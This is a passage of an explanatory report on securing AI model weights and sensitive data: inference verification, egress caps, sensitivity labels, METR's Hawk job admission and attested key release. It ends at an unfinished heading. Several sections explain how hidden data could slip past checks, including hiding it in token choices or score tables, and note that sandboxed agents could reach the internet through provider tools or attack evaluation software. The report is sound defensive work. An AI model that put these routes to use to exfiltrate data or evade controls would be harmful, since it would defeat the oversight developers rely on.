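A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed, which the server can record. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and get nearly the same answer. In the proposed system, the provider logs all three along with the answer, and a separate server checks a random sample. If a thief has altered an answer to carry hidden data, some of its tokens will probably differ from those the model would have chosen. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens at once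 instead of producing them one by one.

The repeated answer sometimes differs from the original because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they handle together. In the researchers' experiments, rounding left more than one possible token about 2% of the time. A thief could hide data in these variations, so the researchers calculated the most data that any thief could send without triggering the check. They tested four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check left less than 0.5% of the output's capacity available for hidden data, which would slow a theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about a day.

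This could make a fairly generous cap workable. At 5.5 gigabytes a day, 0.5% of the traffic is about 27 megabytes. A thief would need 200 years to send out the full 2-terabyte model, or about two years if they could shrink it 100-fold.

The check's false alarm rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, while its list of results gives 0.01%. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a service producing a billion tokens a day would have up to 10 million false alarms at 1% and about 100,000 at 0.01%. Either number is too many for people to review one at a time, so a security team would have to look for users or machines with unusually many alarms.

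The guarantee also assumes that the checking server is trustworthy, the logs are safe from tampering, and the thief can't predict which answers the server will check. The thief must also have no covert channel, such as message timing. The system by itself only detects hidden data, although a provider could hold back each answer until it passes the check. The researchers say the system is not a sufficient defence against weight theft on its own.

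A more basic limit is that the method works only when the provider knows which calculation should have produced the answer. When a job runs new code, the provider has no independent standard to compare the output with, and running a malicious script again would reproduce the leak. The method is best suited to platforms that keep the weights in a separate service and let other jobs send it queries.

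### Compressing legitimate text

A platform can lower its cap on outgoing data without turning customers away if legitimate answers take up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests three ways to compress text written by language models. The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, measured in tokens, so lower is better.

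The first method preserves every word. A language model on both sides of the boundary predicts the text, so predictable words take up very little space. A general-purpose model compressed text to 0.18 of its original size, and versions adapted to particular topics compressed it to 0.09, compared with 0.77 for the widely used program gzip. The adapted versions' 11-fold compression nearly cancels out the 14-fold compression shown for the small Qwen model's weights.

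In the second method, the model rewrites its answer as briefly as possible before the answer is compressed. This lowered the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04 on competition mathematics problems. Choosing the most compressible answer from several candidates did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the researchers did not measure whether the shorter answers were as clear or complete. A student who wants an explanation might well prefer the longer version.

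In the third method, a small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer, asks the larger Claude Opus ten yes-or-no questions about it, and then revises the draft. Only Opus's ten replies, 10 bits in total, have to leave the protected environment. On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, this recovered 23–72% of the gap on easier tests and 7–38% on harder ones.

Opus contributed less than those figures suggest. When Haiku answered its own questions, it did about as well on several tests. On one set of algebra problems it recovered 28.6% alone and 27.5% with Opus, and on competition mathematics it did better alone. The largest clear benefit from Opus was in geometry, where recovery rose from 28.1% to 37.3%. Opus also had the correct answers for reference during the main experiment, which it would not have in normal use.

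Lossless compression therefore seems the most practical of the three for now, because it doesn't change the text users receive. Rinberg and colleagues propose combining the methods, with the strictest caps on the most capable models, which would communicate only through a smaller model outside. They also warn that a thief could use the same techniques to get more secret text through a given cap. This matters little for weights, which do not compress like ordinary prose, but it weakens the protection of confidential documents.

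### Small secrets

Caps do little to protect small assets. The times below assume that a thief can use the whole daily allowance. The last row uses the number of passwords, keys and other credentials that agents read at OpenAI in July 2026, and assumes that each is one kilobyte.

| Asset | 5.5 GB a day | 340 MB a day | 55 MB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 8 billion parameters (16 GB) | 2.9 days | 47 days | 291 days |
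| One million customer records (1 GB) | 4.4 hours | 2.9 days | 18 days |
| Source code (500 MB) | 2.2 hours | 1.5 days | 9 days |
| 956 credentials (about 1 MB) | 15 seconds | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |

Customer records are mostly text, so a thief could probably compress them to a third of their size or less and finish sooner. To delay the theft of the credentials by even a month, the platform would have to let out less than 32 kilobytes a day, about 10 pages of text, and hardly any job could work under that limit.

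A small theft can also lead to a larger one if a stolen credential opens a copy of the weights on a system without an egress cap. The thief then no longer needs to send 2 terabytes through the protected boundary, so passwords and keys to model storage need their own protection.

### Training across several sites

Some companies want to train one model in several data centres at once, which requires large transfers between them. Commonly, each site calculates an adjustment for every parameter, and the sites regularly combine their results. For a model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, one set of adjustments takes up 2 terabytes, as much as the weights themselves. Under a cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day, a single exchange would take a year. Exchanging one set a day would require 23 megabytes per second, which is enough to copy the entire model out every day.

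The platform could treat the link between sites as internal and cap only the traffic that leaves the group of sites. Security would then depend on nobody being able to tap or redirect the link. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question whether even several layers of encryption could protect such a long-distance link against the most capable states.

For now, the draft keeps each protected zone within one facility and forbids direct network connections between zones. Transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted physical media. According to the draft, these restrictions may make training across sites infeasible, or at least very different from current practice. One speculative option in the draft is for sites to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange their adjustments to the model once a day on physical drives.

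## Matching data sensitivity to the environment

An egress cap limits how much data can leave and an allowlist limits where it can go, so neither distinguishes a gigabyte of patient records from a gigabyte of public text. Sensitivity labels make that distinction, which matters most for assets small enough to fit under a cap.

### What a label records

A label needs a scale to record how much harm disclosure would do. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199, provides the US government's basic scale for federal information other than classified national security material. Officials rate the harm that each of three kinds of failure could do: disclosure (a loss of confidentiality), unauthorised changes (a loss of integrity) and disruption of access (a loss of availability).

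| Impact | Expected harm | What that could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor financial loss; the organisation still does its main work, but noticeably less well |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant financial loss; significant harm to people, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Major financial loss; the organisation cannot do part of its main work; deaths or life-threatening injuries |

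In one of NIST's examples, a law enforcement agency's most sensitive investigation files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability. Information on a public website rates "not applicable" for confidentiality because it is already public, but it still rates moderate for integrity.

An AI company could use the same scale. For confidentiality, which theft threatens, it might rate a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) as not applicable, patient records as moderate and unreleased model weights as high. Another company might reasonably rate the same patient records as high, because NIST expects the ratings to reflect each organisation's circumstances. A companion catalogue from NIST recommends levels, with reasons, for common types of government information. It builds on a 2007 list of government activities, so it is probably little help with model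 weights.

NIST also requires agencies to protect passwords and cryptographic keys at the level of the most sensitive information on the system. A key that opens the weight store should therefore carry the same label as the weights.

The scale's top rating, "High," covers both a loss that would cripple one agency and the theft of a model that could endanger many people. RAND's security levels separate such cases better because they rate the attacker. A company holding valuable weights probably needs both kinds of rating.

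### The matching rule and its origins

Labels become useful when data may enter an environment only if that environment is approved for the data's label. ISOO, the US office that oversees how agencies handle classified information, applies a version of this rule to AI systems and their connections. Agency staff may not enter classified or controlled information into an AI system that connects to the internet or to any environment without the right accreditation (ISOO, 2026).

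Bell and LaPadula (1973) formalized this idea in *Secure Computer Systems*. They modelled a computer on which people with different security clearances share one collection of files. Each program has a clearance level and a set of "need-to-know" categories, such as project numbers. Each file has a classification level and its own categories. A program may access a file only if its clearance is at least as high as the file's classification and its categories include all of the file's.

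Bell and LaPadula proved that enforcing this condition on every new access keeps a system secure (by their definition, free of forbidden accesses) if it starts secure and its labels stay fixed. The proof is by induction, because the first state is secure and each step adds only permitted accesses.

The condition controls what a program may open but not what it then does with the contents. In Bell and LaPadula's example, a program can add text to a file. If the text is more secret than the file's label, people cleared only for that label can then read it. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) describes a rule that prevents this. A program may read only from files at or below its own class and write only to files at or above it, so information never moves to a lower class.

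Denning's main contribution was to work out what label a result should have. If data from files A and B may each flow into file C, a program could copy both into C's class and multiply them there, so a consistent policy must also allow the combination into C. The result of combining A and B therefore belongs to the lowest class that both may flow into, called their least upper bound. A lattice is a set of classes in which every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

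A platform that follows this rule doesn't have to analyze a job's code, because the labels on the inputs determine the label on the output. Denning also showed that if each step complies with the labels, any sequence of steps does too. The platform can therefore check jobs one at a time, even if one job's output becomes another's input. This would block the route through storage shared with a less protected cluster.

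Denning explains why labelling an output by its contents fails. For example, if a job creates an empty file only when a certain patient has diabetes, anyone who can see whether the file exists learns the diagnosis. Labelling the output by everything the job read catches this leak, but not leaks through covert channels, which Denning left out of the model.

Denning noted that a program could deliberately attempt forbidden operations so that the record of failures encodes a secret. A platform can avoid this by comparing labels before the job starts, because the refusal then depends only on the labels and not on the data's contents. The environment's approval also has to stay fixed. Denning pointed out that if users' clearances rose to match whatever they read, an uncleared user could gain top-secret clearance by opening a top-secret file.

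### A worked calculation

The rule can also be applied to clusters, though neither paper was about them, if the environment's approval replaces the program's clearance. Each label consists of a level and a set of categories. The levels here run from 0 for public data to 3 for data whose disclosure would do the most harm.

One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. A job takes the least label that dominates the labels of all its inputs, which combines the highest level among them with every category that any of them has. The job's outputs get the same label.

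Suppose a hospital and an AI company want to fine-tune an unreleased model on patient records and then test it on a public benchmark, all in one job.

| Input | Level | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | 0 | none |
| Unreleased weights | 3 | {weights} |
| Patient records | 2 | {health} |

Level: max(0, 3, 2) = 3

Categories: {} ∪ {weights} ∪ {health} = {weights, health}

The job is labeled (3, {weights, health}). It must not run on the company's most secure cluster, which is approved for (3, {weights}). The cluster's level is high enough, but it has no approval for health data. Its administrators may be excellent at protecting models but have no legal basis for holding patient records, or no way to keep other researchers on the cluster from reading them. The job must not run on the hospital's own system either, because that system is approved for (2, {health}), so its level is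 too low and it lacks the weights category.

Neither of those two environments is stronger in every respect. Ranking them on a single scale from weak to strong would hide this, because the hospital's cluster would rank lower and the records would go to the company's cluster.

The partners could get a new environment approved for (3, {weights, health}). Or they could remove identifying details from the records and ask a reviewer to confirm that the health category no longer applies, which would bring the job down to (3, {weights}). The benchmark test could run as a separate job, but it would still need an environment approved for (3, {weights, health}) because the fine-tuned model it tests has inherited that classification.

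Adding categories also quickly multiplies the number of possible labels. Four levels and 10 categories allow 4 × 2^10 = 4,096 labels. No organisation will build that many environments, and working schemes use only a handful.

### Tiers at the Alan Turing Institute

A data safe haven is a secure computing environment where researchers can analyse data they are not allowed to remove. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a design for such environments, developed in work led from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The design sorts research into five tiers, each with its own rules for networks, software and access.

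| Tier | Typical data | Outbound internet | Software packages | Where researchers connect from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public data | Allowed | Any | Anywhere |
| 1 | Data meant for publication, private for now | Allowed | Any | Anywhere |
| 2 | Confidential data whose disclosure would do little damage; records with identities reliably disguised | Blocked | Complete mirror, up to six weeks behind | The institution's network |
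| 3 | Most personal data; sensitive commercial data | Blocked | Approved packages only | A managed computer in a room with controlled entry |
| 4 | Data that could put people in danger or attract state attackers | Blocked | Approved packages only | A managed computer in a high-security room |

Internet access goes from open at Tier 1 to none at Tier 2, but Arenas and colleagues consider the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 the most important, for both researchers' productivity and the organisation's risk. From Tier 3 upwards they expect outsiders to try to break in, and at Tier 4 they also expect hostile actors to try to join the project team.

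Each stage of a project gets a separate environment, created from code and isolated from the others. When the project ends, staff delete its storage. The isolation partly serves the purpose of categories, because two Tier 3 projects can't read each other's data.

The Alan Turing Institute has turned the design into software. According to its *Sensitivity tiers*, researchers at Tier 2 can use a proxy server to install any package from the main public collections for the programming languages Python and R. At Tier 3 they can install only an agreed subset. The Institute's *Determine security tier* adds that both tiers forbid copying and pasting to the researcher's own computer and require approval before any data leaves.

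Package access is also the only exception to the isolation. The Alan Turing Institute's *Security evaluation checklist* describes this access as indirect and read-only, and has staff confirm that attempts to reach the internet from inside fail. Like OpenAI's package mirror, the package proxy could provide a route out of the environment even when that check passes, so it also needs testing against a deliberate attack.

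The software does not support Tier 4, and according to its documentation, the Institute had not yet worked on a project at that level. Under the paper's definition, a leading developer's unreleased weights would belong in Tier 4 because they are commercially sensitive and states are likely to target them. The safe havens are therefore a good model for protecting patient records and ordinary commercial data, but they provide little experience to draw on for the most valuable weights.

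### Zones in the SL5 draft

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* starts with protecting model weights from the most capable attackers. It sorts systems into zones by how directly they can reach a protected model.

Weight Enclaves contain the systems that read the weights, such as those that train a model, run it or study its internals. Only code that has passed testing and been cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write code interactively. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits outgoing data.

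The wider SL5 Network has no connection to outside networks but gives researchers more freedom. Its main use is research that AI models carry out themselves. Models inside an enclave can write experiments, which run in the wider network on confined machines with few privileges and no direct access to the weights. Both the enclaves and the wider network are in physically secured areas called Red Zones. Black Zones have no network path to protected information, though they may be in the same building.

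The enclave's rule on code adds a requirement that the Bell–LaPadula condition lacks. In a scheme based only on labels, any script may run on the weights if the environment has the right approval, even a script with a poisoned library. The draft requires the code itself to be approved before it enters the enclave, which slows work to a degree that most research clusters would find hard to accept.

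Labels also don't keep dangerous data out. A public dataset has the label (0, none), so it may enter every environment, but the Hugging Face attackers used a malicious dataset to get in. Under the draft, all outside data waits in a separate staging area for automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. The draft says even the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

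The draft's five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5, grade staff rather than data. They work like clearances, and only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort. The zones are designed around models, so a company that also trains on patient records would need to divide them further.

### Wrong and missing labels

The person submitting a job should not be able to set or lower the labels on its inputs, because a thief who could mark weights as public would defeat the scheme. Honest mistakes are harder to prevent. Arenas and colleagues observe that the two parties to a project have opposite incentives, since the organisation that supplies the data loses little if the tier is too high, while the researchers bear less of the risk if it is too low.

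They propose that both parties classify the work separately and then agree on a tier. If the work is likely to reach Tier 2 or above, an independent referee also classifies it. If the project goes ahead without agreement, the highest tier that anyone proposed applies. While the classification is being decided, the data is normally held in a Tier 3 environment, which is more protection than most data needs.

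A compute platform could similarly apply default deny to labels, giving unlabelled data a high label until someone has examined it. This is the right rule for new data, but on a cluster with years of unlabelled files it would stop a large share of jobs on the first day. An administrator would probably have to start with the storage that holds weights and personal data, then move on to the rest.

Arenas and colleagues warn that systematic over-classification increases the risk to data, because capable researchers work around rules that seem pointless, for example by copying a dataset to their own laptops. They also recommend recording how people handle even Tier 0 data, so that if a label turns out to be too low, someone can trace what happened in the meantime. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Built-in technical controls*, the Institute does not generally use its safe haven for Tiers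 0 and 1, so these records would have to come from another system.

Independent classification seems likely to catch many mistakes, but the paper proposes the process without measuring how often classifiers disagree or get a label wrong. The process also relies on unpaid referees, and Arenas and colleagues accept that building a pool of them will take time.

### Checkpoints, adapters, embeddings and logs

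Much of what a job produces is derived data, meaning anything computed from labelled data. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, Australian, New Zealand and British security agencies, recommends that an AI system's output generally have the same classification as its input. This applies Denning's rule and is a safe default, but it is often stricter than necessary, by an amount that depends on the output.

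| Derived data | What it may reveal | Case for a lower label |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint or fine-tuned weights | The whole model, and possibly some training records | Weak |
| Adapter | Possibly some training records, but little about the base model | An adapter is of limited use without the model it modifies, so it might lose the weights category but keep health |
| Embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of text) | Possibly the gist of the original text | Weak if the text is sensitive, since embeddings are built to preserve its meaning |
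| Logs | Anything the script prints, including whole records | Strong for a fixed set of numbers, weak for free text |
| Test scores | Usually very little | Strong, if the scores are few and in a set format |

A model fine-tuned from a public one can also inherit sensitivity from its training data. If a hospital fine-tunes an open-weight model on patient records, the inputs are (0, none) and (2, {health}), so the new model is (2, {health}). An engineer who thinks of it as a copy of the public model may well publish it. Arenas and colleagues would treat many such models as personal data until an expert has judged whether they could be used to identify anyone.

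Experts may find that hard to judge. In 2019, Arenas and colleagues knew of no guidelines for checking the output of complex machine-learning methods, although guidance existed for tables and simple statistical models. DARE UK, a British programme on research with sensitive data, describes a project launched in September 2025 that is still exploring how to check outputs at scale.

A mathematical guarantee could replace some of this judgement. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) treats a label as the list of people who may read an item. The strictest standard, non-interference, requires that the answers a person gets do not depend at all on data they may not read. The paper relates this to differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the result. A hospital could use differential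 privacy to justify a lower label for a model trained on patient records. However, NSA notes that stronger privacy tends to reduce accuracy and that such techniques can require a lot of computing. Differential privacy also does nothing for the weights category, because a fine-tuned model is largely a copy of the base model, however little it learned from each patient.

Someone may be removed from a document's access list after a model has trained on it. Changing the document's label doesn't remove what the model learned, so the platform needs to track which models used the document. NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of where data came from and what happened to it. With such a record, an administrator can at least find the affected models and restrict them.

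### Harmless parts and sensitive combinations

The calculation doesn't account for sensitivity that arises only when inputs are combined. Arenas and colleagues give the example of an analysis of public social media posts that identifies people who may have an undiagnosed neurological condition. Every input is labeled (0, none), so the output gets the same label, but it is health information about identifiable people and belongs at Tier 3 or above.

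Categories solve this problem when someone has foreseen it. Denning describes a database with a list of names and a list of salaries. If names and salaries each have their own category, a table that pairs them has both categories, and an environment can be approved for either list but not for the table. This doesn't help with public posts, which nobody had a reason to categorize.

Arenas and colleagues therefore classify a "work package", which consists of the datasets, the planned analysis, the tools and the expected results. If researchers add a dataset or change their purpose, they have a new work package, and everyone who supplied data must agree on its tier. This handles the social media case well if the researchers recognise what their analysis will produce and are honest about it.

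The process suits a project with a few datasets and several months to run. A busy AI platform may start thousands of jobs a day, too many for people to discuss one by one. The platform could classify each type of job once, such as nightly tests of a particular model, and send a job to a reviewer only when the job reads an unusual pair of datasets. That would miss combinations nobody has thought of and data that someone joins outside the platform.

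The SL5 draft identifies a similar gap in hardware. AI chips can check that each operation is authorised, but current ones cannot stop someone from combining authorised operations to move data out. The draft suggests either checking the order of operations as well as each one individually, or allowing only operations verified to be safe in combination. It presents both approaches as promising but unfinished.

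### Labels that only rise

Under the inheritance rule, an output's label can never be lower than that of any input, so data moves towards the highest labels over time. Suppose a team keeps one log file for all its jobs, and one job labelled (3, {weights, health}) adds a line to it. The file now has that label, and so does every report computed from it. NIST's rule for whole systems has the same effect, because a system takes the highest rating of anything on it.

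If 20 teams each use access lists to restrict their documents to their own members, and nobody belongs to all 20 teams, a model trained on all the documents has no permitted users.

Someone therefore has to be able to lower labels. Bell and LaPadula proved that a system can allow this and still meet their definition of security, but the proof doesn't cover when lowering a label is wise. By that definition, a system that relabelled every file as public would be secure. They were more doubtful about raising a file's classification while the system is running, which they thought created severe questions about usability. A program that already has the file open might no longer have a high enough clearance.

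In the Turing design, any output that leaves an environment counts as a new work package and is classified again. Reviewers receive the script that produced the output so they can verify how it came from the sensitive data. If the data's owner agreed in advance to a particular kind of output, such as a summary statistic, the lead researcher and a referee can release it without asking the owner again. A platform can automate part of this process with a release gate.

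Review works best for small outputs in a predictable format. A person can check a table of 20 averages and the script behind it in an afternoon, but reading a training script won't reveal what a neural network has memorised. Checkpoints will therefore usually keep their high sensitivity labels, and a platform should plan enough secure storage and computing capacity for them.

An organisation can also slow the rise in labels so that fewer outputs need review. Separate log files for each label keep one sensitive job from restricting everyone's records, and a job that reads only the data it needs starts with a lower label. Denning mentions a mechanism that lowers a file's class when lower-class data replaces its contents, which is safe only if none of the old contents remain. Deleting a project's storage when the project ends follows the same reasoning, and it takes much less work than having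 a referee review every file.

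## Checking a job before it runs and its output before it leaves

A platform can combine egress restrictions and data classification in one procedure that begins when someone submits a job and ends when its output leaves. The labels on the job's inputs then determine where it may run, which connections it may open and how closely someone checks its results.

### Seven steps from submission to release

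The procedure below is a synthesis of existing controls and does not come from a single standard.

| Step | What the platform does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the submitter | Checks the login and ties the job to a person and a service account | A stranger can run code, and nobody can trace a theft |
| Look up the inputs | Finds the label of every dataset, model, code repository and credential the job will read | A job that reads weights looks like one that reads public text |
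| Compute the job's label | Combines the labels of all the inputs | The job may enter an environment with approval for only some of its inputs |
| Compare it with the target environment | Refuses the job unless the environment's approval covers the label | Weights load on a machine whose other users or administrators can copy them |
| Attach network rules and storage permissions | Applies the allowlist, egress cap and file access that suit the label | The job gets the platform's defaults, which may include the open internet and every bucket |
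| Run the job | Holds it to the code, inputs and services in its submission | The job passes the check with one script and runs another |
| Check the output | Keeps results and logs at a release gate until they pass | The weights leave as an ordinary checkpoint |

The platform has to finish the comparison before it mounts any storage; otherwise, a job could read the data before it fails the check. Code and credentials also count as inputs, so a job that receives the key to a weight store takes on the key's label even if its only dataset is public text.

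Checking logins does not stop an attacker who has stolen a valid credential. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reported that in March an attacker took a key for public models from a web app that a researcher had put online. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was used to heavy traffic from its own experiments and could not set a spending limit on that key. The attacker did not gain access to private models because the researcher had none. A credential that works only for one job's inputs and expires when the job ends would further limit the damage from such a theft.

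### How METR's Hawk admits a job

METR runs evaluations on a platform called Hawk, which implements several of these steps, according to its documentation. METR sorts its data into four categories: published material, unpublished data and keys for public models, data and keys for private models, and highly sensitive information such as a developer's model architectures or release dates. Hawk uses access groups as labels for models and restricted code, and a person must belong to the matching groups to use them.

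According to METR's *Running Evaluations*, a submission has to list every model the run may call, including those that grade or monitor the model under test. Hawk cannot find them all itself, because a task may name a model anywhere in its settings. In a mode called restricted credentials, Hawk lets a run call only the listed models.

A run can also read transcripts of earlier runs. Hawk checks each transcript at launch and again whenever someone resumes the run. One rule can stop a company's model from reading transcripts of another company's private model, which in effect treats the reading model as a target environment. Some operators let submitters override this rule. But if a transcript is labeled with a private access group that none of its recorded models belongs to, Hawk refuses the transcript and stops the run, regardless of any override.

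Results inherit restrictions much as Denning's rule requires. According to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*, the access groups on a run's output must cover every restriction it has inherited, and Hawk works out the groups if the submitter leaves them blank.

Hawk's network rules depend on a job's isolation level, not on these groups. The submitter chooses the level, or the operator's default applies. At the strict level, the sandbox can reach only the destinations that the submission names. According to METR's *Isolation Levels*, Hawk refuses a task that it cannot run with every strict control in place. This is a good principle for any platform, since a job that quietly runs without a control is worse than one that fails. A platform that holds weights should also set the level from the job's label, because a submitter in a hurry might choose a looser one.

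Part of each job also runs outside the sandbox. The tested model's commands run inside it, where outbound traffic is off by default. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that the runner, the program that manages the evaluation, has open internet access because it needs to call models and install packages. Hawk builds on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has the same division. AISI has acknowledged that agents may in future try to attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox.

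This division protects against the model under test, but much less against a malicious submitter or a poisoned task package, because task code also runs in the runner. Hawk normally reaches models through a proxy to outside providers, so it is better evidence about protecting access to models and their transcripts than about protecting weights.

### Three jobs

Suppose a company uses sensitivity levels from 0 to 3 and one category, for weights. It rents a cluster approved for (1, none) and owns a restricted cluster approved for (3, {weights}). Its scripts are internal but not very sensitive, so each is labeled (1, none).

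| Job | Inputs | Job's label | Target environment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a public model on public data | Model (0, none); data (0, none); script (1, none) | (1, none) | Rented cluster | Admit |
| Study an unreleased model's internals | Weights (3, {weights}); script (1, none) | (3, {weights}) | Rented cluster | Refuse |
| Evaluate the unreleased model | Weights (3, {weights}); benchmark (0, none); script (1, none) | (3, {weights}) | Restricted cluster | Admit |

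The fine-tuning job can have a broad allowlist that includes public package sites. A malicious library in the job could steal an internal script and a slightly altered public model, which would do little harm. The tuned model inherits (1, none) from the script, so someone has to approve it before the company publishes it.

The platform rejects the job to study the unreleased model before any of the weights reach the rented cluster. Tighter network rules would not change the decision, because the cluster's administrators are not approved to hold the weights. The researcher can resubmit the job to the restricted cluster.

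Even there, the researcher will have to do most of the analysis inside the cluster. Such studies record activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it processes text. A model with 100 layers and 16,000 values per layer, at 2 bytes each, produces:

100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 megabytes per token

A passage of 1,000 tokens produces 3.2 gigabytes, more than half of a 5.5-gigabyte daily cap that the whole cluster shares. Charts and short summaries are small enough to leave after review.

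The evaluation job runs with a short allowlist and may read only its listed inputs. It writes two files to its output folder, a 40-kilobyte table of scores and a 2-terabyte checkpoint that the script saved while converting the model to another format. Both files inherit the label (3, {weights}). A program at the release gate confirms that the table has the expected columns, and a reviewer then lowers the table's label to (1, none) for release. The gate blocks the checkpoint, which contains the entire model, and it stays in restricted storage.

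Tables of this size are a poor way to steal the model:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 40,000 bytes = 50,000,000 tables

At 1,000 tables a day, stealing the weights would take 137 years, or about 500 days if the thief could shrink them 100-fold. But a single table could carry a password. If the table has 1,000 rows with scores from 0.0 to 100.0, each score has 1,001 possible values and can hold about 10 bits. The scores can therefore carry about 1.25 kilobytes, or 1/32 of the file's size, even if the gate fills in the task names and fixes the row order. That is enough for a one-kilobyte credential. Rounding to whole percentages would cut the capacity to about 830 bytes. For the most sensitive clusters, the gate could recompute the scores from the model's saved answers, using code that the submitter did not write.

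### When a job changes after the check

An admission check covers a job as submitted, but the job may later mount new data, install different code or call another service. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

Suppose the fine-tuning job in the rented cluster tries to open the unreleased weights an hour after it starts. If its service account can read every bucket in the company, the admission check won't stop it. Storage and the network should therefore enforce labels too. The storage service should accept only a credential limited to the job's declared inputs, and should compare labels each time the job opens a file. The network should allow connections only to services approved for the job's label. If the job needs something new, the submitter sends it through admission again.

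Hawk does some of this. According to METR's *Security*, its token broker exchanges the submitter's login for storage credentials tied to one job. For runs that use the submitter's own credentials, an operator can also require proof that each request comes from the job it names, but this setting is off by default. Without it, a run whose submitter has broad permissions could obtain credentials for another job's files.

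Short expiry times reduce the damage from a stolen credential, but they protect small assets less than large ones. A copied job token in Hawk can work for up to an hour. In that time, a 1-gigabit-per-second connection can carry 450 gigabytes. That is less than a quarter of a 2-terabyte model, but 28 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Inputs and code can change too. If someone rewrites a transcript after a Hawk run on the cluster has started reading it, the run gets an error instead of a mixture of versions. Code is harder to fix to one version because a submission may point to a branch of a code repository, and anyone who can edit the branch can replace the code after approval. Hawk warns about such sources by default, and operators can make it refuse them. The check still misses changeable packages that an approved package pulls in and code that a task downloads while it runs.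 The platform must rely on network and storage rules to contain that code.

A job may also get around its network rules by calling a permitted service. Some AI providers let models run web searches or code on the provider's servers, so an agent in a sealed sandbox could reach the internet through them. METR advises treating access to such a tool as network access. Hawk can reject requests for these tools at the strict level, but when an operator turns this restriction on, runs already in progress keep their old permissions until someone resumes them. An administrator who tightens a rule in response to an attack therefore also has to stop the jobs that started under the old rule.

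### Releasing keys only to approved machines

Even when software compares each job with its target environment, a faulty scheduler or a wrong entry in the list of approved clusters could still send weights to the wrong place. Attestation can protect against such errors. It is a cryptographic proof, rooted in hardware, of which software and configuration a machine is running. The company keeps the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine that supplies the right proof.

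Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how this works for a service that answers requests with a model. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts them in ordinary storage. Engineers build the program that will load the model, then record the program's measurements, which are digital fingerprints that change if anyone alters the software. A machine then starts the program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read.

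The program creates a temporary public and private key. The hardware signs a document that contains the public key and measurements of the running software. A key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those the owner has approved. If they match, the service encrypts the weights' decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the program in the protected area has the private key needed to recover the decryption key and decrypt the model.

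If the scheduler mistakenly sent the evaluation job to the rented cluster, the job would not be able to open the encrypted file there.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of a reference architecture for running models on infrastructure their owners do not control, divides these duties among several parties. The model's owner decides which software may receive the key, and a key-release authority applies that policy. The customer decides which data goes in, where the answers go and what the logs may contain. The platform operator runs the machines and never holds readable weights or keys, but it can switch a machine off or refuse to run the job.

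This arrangement suits one audited program that serves many requests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect the program to be a general-purpose loader that seldom changes, whereas a research cluster receives new code all day. The owner of the weights could approve each new script, which would be slow, or approve a program that runs any script it receives. In the second case, attestation would prove only that a sound machine is running an unknown script.

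*Confidential Inference Systems* does not cover training, fine-tuning or research into a model's internals. Of the three jobs above, the evaluation could use the paper's design if its script ran outside the protected area and sent questions to the model. Studying the model's internals would require running code inside the protected area, and someone would have to audit that code first.

### What attested key release leaves exposed

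Anyone who can edit the key policy can get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over an administrator's cloud account, adds themselves to the policy, and decrypts the weights without attacking the protected machine. An owner can avoid this by running the key service on its own hardware, but building a secure one is difficult. The owner can also generate and keep the key inside the protected area. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, although some current products make it hard because their protected areas have no permanent storage.

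The list of approved software also needs maintenance. If engineers retire a version of the loader because it has a security flaw but leave its measurements on the list, a thief can start the old version, pass attestation, receive the key and exploit the flaw. The key service should also refuse machines in debug mode, which lets someone outside watch what happens in the protected area.

Attestation cannot reveal an attack that happened before the measurement. If a thief compromises the computer that builds the loader, the measurements will accurately describe a malicious program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest guarding against this with reproducible builds, in which several parties separately compile the same source code and compare the results. NVIDIA says its design also does not protect against vulnerable model-serving code, applications that log sensitive data, compromised key administrators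 or physical attacks.

Physical attacks are a particular concern because the weights have to be readable during computation. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that confidential computing on NVIDIA's chips controls access to the memory that holds the weights but doesn't encrypt its contents, so someone who could probe the chip or bypass its firmware might read the weights. Their software shuffles the weights across memory, which makes a raw copy harder to reassemble but doesn't make theft impossible. They report that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10–20% and that most models run without it.

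An approved machine can also leak through its normal output, so attested key release still needs an egress cap and a release gate.

### Two-person approval

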